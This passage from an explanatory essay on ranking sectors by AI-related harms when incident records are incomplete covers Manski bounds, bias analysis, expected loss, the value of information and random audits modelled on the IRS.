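B ranks above A because even B's lowest figure is higher than A's highest. C can't be ranked because it might have the fewest harms of the three or the most.

A supplies 85% of the records, but under these ranges its share of the harm is at most about 39%, which it reaches with its own highest figure and the lowest ones for B and C. For A to match B, B's recording probability would have to be at least 6.7%, so someone who disputes the ranking can argue about whether it is that high.

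The economist Charles Manski developed a strict version of this approach. His bounds start with no assumptions about the missing data. Suppose a researcher wants to check 1,000 AI-drafted medical notes, but clinics release only 800, of which 40 contain a serious error. The other 200 could contain anywhere from no errors to 200, so the error rate for all 1,000 is between 4% and 24%. Adding assumptions narrows the range. If the withheld notes are at least as bad as the released ones, but no more than three times as bad, the rate is between 5% and 7%. A reader who doubts the second assumption can use the wider range.

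With incident counts, the number of missing cases is itself unknown. Thirty records show only that at least 30 harms occurred, and the upper limit is the number of opportunities for harm, which may be in the millions. The bounds for C therefore depend almost entirely on the range of recording probabilities. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests using Manski's bounds, among other methods, to test its own risk model against incident databases.

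Epidemiologists often use quantitative bias analysis, in which the analyst chooses not just a range of recording probabilities but a distribution of how likely each one is. The analyst then draws thousands of values from the distribution by computer, corrects the counts with each, and reports how the results vary. In their simulation, Mengesha and colleagues also exclude any total lower than the number of harms already on record.

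The choice of distribution can decide whether C ranks above A. If every recording probability in the table is equally likely, C has more harms than A in about 26% of draws. If every harm total in the table is equally likely, C has more in about 86%. Both choices sound neutral, and both use the same ranges. B outranks A in every draw under both distributions, so that conclusion doesn't depend on which one is used. A bias analysis that reports "C is probably worse than A" should show that the result holds under more than one reasonable distribution.

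### Severity and preventability

The sector with the most harms isn't necessarily the best place to spend money. Srivastava and Sah break down the expected loss from an AI system into three factors:

expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that a failure causes harm × average severity of the harm

A company can reduce some losses by testing its software and others by letting people stop the system before it acts. Srivastava and Sah show that the best budget divides spending so that the last dollar spent on each measure prevents the same amount of loss. The same reasoning applies to dividing spending among sectors.

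Suppose an agency has $1 million for one prevention program.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible harms | 7,500–15,000 | 20,000–100,000 | 3,000–60,000 |
| Average loss per harm | $2,000 | $500 | $5,000 |
| Share of harms the program prevents | 10% | 2% | 5% |
| Losses prevented | $1.5–3.0 million | $0.2–1.0 million | $0.75–15 million |

A now beats B, even though B has more harms. C could be a waste of money or by far the best choice.

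Such figures need careful sourcing. Srivastava and Sah illustrate their formula with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty software. They chose it partly because its losses are well documented. They calculate from that single loss that the firm's deployment had a 98% chance of failing, which treats one disaster as the average outcome. An analyst who takes every severity figure from famous cases will reintroduce observability bias through the average loss.

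Money also can't represent every harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels on their severity scale may not be equivalent across types of harm, so a million deaths and a lasting authoritarian regime may not be equally severe. Listing deaths, financial losses and rights violations separately avoids converting one into another at a false rate, but someone still has to decide which to prioritize.

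Preventability gets less attention than severity. In a survey, Saeri and colleagues asked how severe each risk would be if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce it. With such efforts, the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%. But the survey didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so Saeri and colleagues warn that it ranks perceived danger, not the return on spending.

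### When a study is worth its cost

Better data has a value the agency can estimate. Before paying for a study, it should ask whether any likely result would move the money. The value of perfect information is:

average benefit if the agency learns the truth before choosing − benefit of the best choice without learning it

Suppose the agency thinks there is a 95% chance that C has 4,000 harms and a 5% chance that it has 40,000. The program in C would then prevent either $1 million or $10 million in losses, with an expected value of $1.45 million. A has about 10,000 harms, so a program there would prevent $2 million. Without a study, the agency should fund A.

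If it knew the truth about C, it would still choose A 95% of the time and switch to C the other 5%. On average it would prevent $2.4 million in harm (0.95 × $2 million + 0.05 × $10 million). Learning the truth about C is therefore worth up to $400,000. A real study would be worth less because it could be wrong.

B probably has the most harms, but measuring it would not change this decision, because B's program prevents less even at its highest figure than A's does at its lowest. Better data on A would not change the decision either, because A's lowest figure, $1.5 million, is still above C's average.

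The 5% is a guess, but the agency can instead calculate how high the chance must be for a study to be worth its cost. If C has 40,000 harms, switching to it gains $8 million, so a reliable $100,000 study is worth doing if the chance that C has that many harms is more than 1.25%. People who disagree about whether the chance is 3% or 10% can still agree to do the study.

If the law requires the agency to spend the $1 million in A, the study has no value for this year's budget. It might still affect next year's, or help persuade a legislature to change the law. If the agency can pay for both the program in A and the measurement of C, it doesn't have to delay one for the other, which makes the evidence dilemma less severe.

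### Choosing how to collect new data

| Method | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated surveys | Harms that victims notice but don't report | Misses harms that victims don't notice |
| Sentinel sites | Trends within institutions | Willing sites may be unusually well run |
| Random audits | Errors that leave a file to examine | Burdens people who did nothing wrong |
| Better report forms | Working out AI's role in reported cases | Adds nothing about unreported cases |

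News coverage affects a yearly survey less than a count of complaints, because the survey uses the same questions each time. A survey is also often the only way to measure harms that happen at home. But small changes are hard to detect. If 2% of people suffered a harm one year and 2.5% the next, surveys of 5,000 people each year would be too small to reliably distinguish that rise from chance.

Sentinel sites are a few places that look for every case, as selected clinics do for influenza. For example, twenty clinics could check all their AI-drafted notes against recordings of the visits. Because the clinics would check equally thoroughly every year, a rise in errors would probably be real. Their error rate would be a less reliable guide to other clinics, since a clinic that volunteers for such checks is likely to be careful in other ways too.

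Random audits are the best way to rank a sector like C, if there are files to examine. Suppose C involves 600,000 automated decisions a year, and reviewers who can recognize a harmful one examine 400 at random. If they find 20 harmful decisions, the true rate is probably between about 3.1% and 7.6%, or roughly 19,000 to 46,000 harms a year. That is enough to rank C above A, which has at most 15,000, but not to tell whether C or B is worse.

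The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already does this with tax returns. It audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year, alongside a separate program that targets returns likely to yield money (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*). The IRS uses the random audits to estimate how much tax people underreport and to train its targeting model. One such estimate put the total gap between taxes owed and paid at $441 billion.

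Henderson and colleagues used past tax audits to test whether one program could both find underpayment and estimate its total. When they always picked the returns that looked most suspicious, their estimates of underpayment across all taxpayers were substantially biased. Even a small amount of random selection greatly reduced the bias, but it didn't guarantee an accurate average. They designed a method that picks suspicious returns more often but gives every other return a known chance of selection. The analyst weights each result by the inverse of that chance, so a return with a 1% chance counts as 100. An AI regulator could choose its inspections the same way. That would also weaken the feedback loop, because some inspectors would always go where there were no records.

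Better report forms are usually the cheapest option, and they could have prevented the confusion over Amazon's CyberTipline reports. But people can only report problems they notice. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that AI agents often produce plausible but wrong results while appearing to work normally. It recommends software that monitors agents for anomalies, and an anonymous reporting system modeled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Improving the forms in sector A would add detail about harms the analyst could already see but leave the ranking of A, B and C just as uncertain.

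### Objections to correcting the counts

Visible harms can be easier to act on. A crash report identifies a vehicle and a place, so an investigator can often work out what to fix. That advantage belongs in the estimate of preventability, where it helped A rank above B. But a harm can also look easy to act on because people have spent years studying it, while nobody has looked for a remedy in a sector that produces few records. An agency could keep most of its money in proven programs and reserve a fixed share, perhaps 5% or 10%, for measuring harms in such sectors.

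Another objection is that corrections present guesses as facts. This happens easily when someone publishes a single corrected number, as the Consumer Federation of America did with its $6.3 billion figure for AI-enabled fraud. But using raw counts also relies on guesses. Ranking sectors by their records assumes that harms are about equally likely to be recorded in every sector, and treating the records as a total assumes that every harm was recorded.

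A dishonest analyst could still choose a range to get the desired answer. An advocate could raise the upper estimate of C's harms from 60,000 to 300,000 by lowering its minimum recording probability from 0.05% to 0.01%. It helps to write down the ranges and the reasons for them before calculating any results, and to publish the raw counts next to the corrected ones. Asking someone with the opposite interest to propose a range would also be a good test.

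The burden of reporting is harder to dismiss. Reviewers of *Underwriting the Agent Economy* doubted that one system could collect enough detail across so many industries without overburdening companies, especially those that merely use AI products. To address this, the proposal would collect only general categories of failure and leave the details to existing industry systems. It would also require companies to disclose severe incidents, because they won't voluntarily report near misses that could hurt their reputations, and insurers have sometimes helped clients bury damaging information.

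Sampling can reduce the burden. Reviewing 400 decisions takes far less staff time than reporting on all 600,000, and it exposes far fewer people's files. The people in the sample still lose some privacy, and critics of the IRS's random audits object that the audits burden taxpayers who did nothing wrong. For partner abuse, the risk of keeping records can outweigh the value of the data. A helpline may reasonably refuse to keep notes that an abuser could find, even if the size of the problem then stays unknown.
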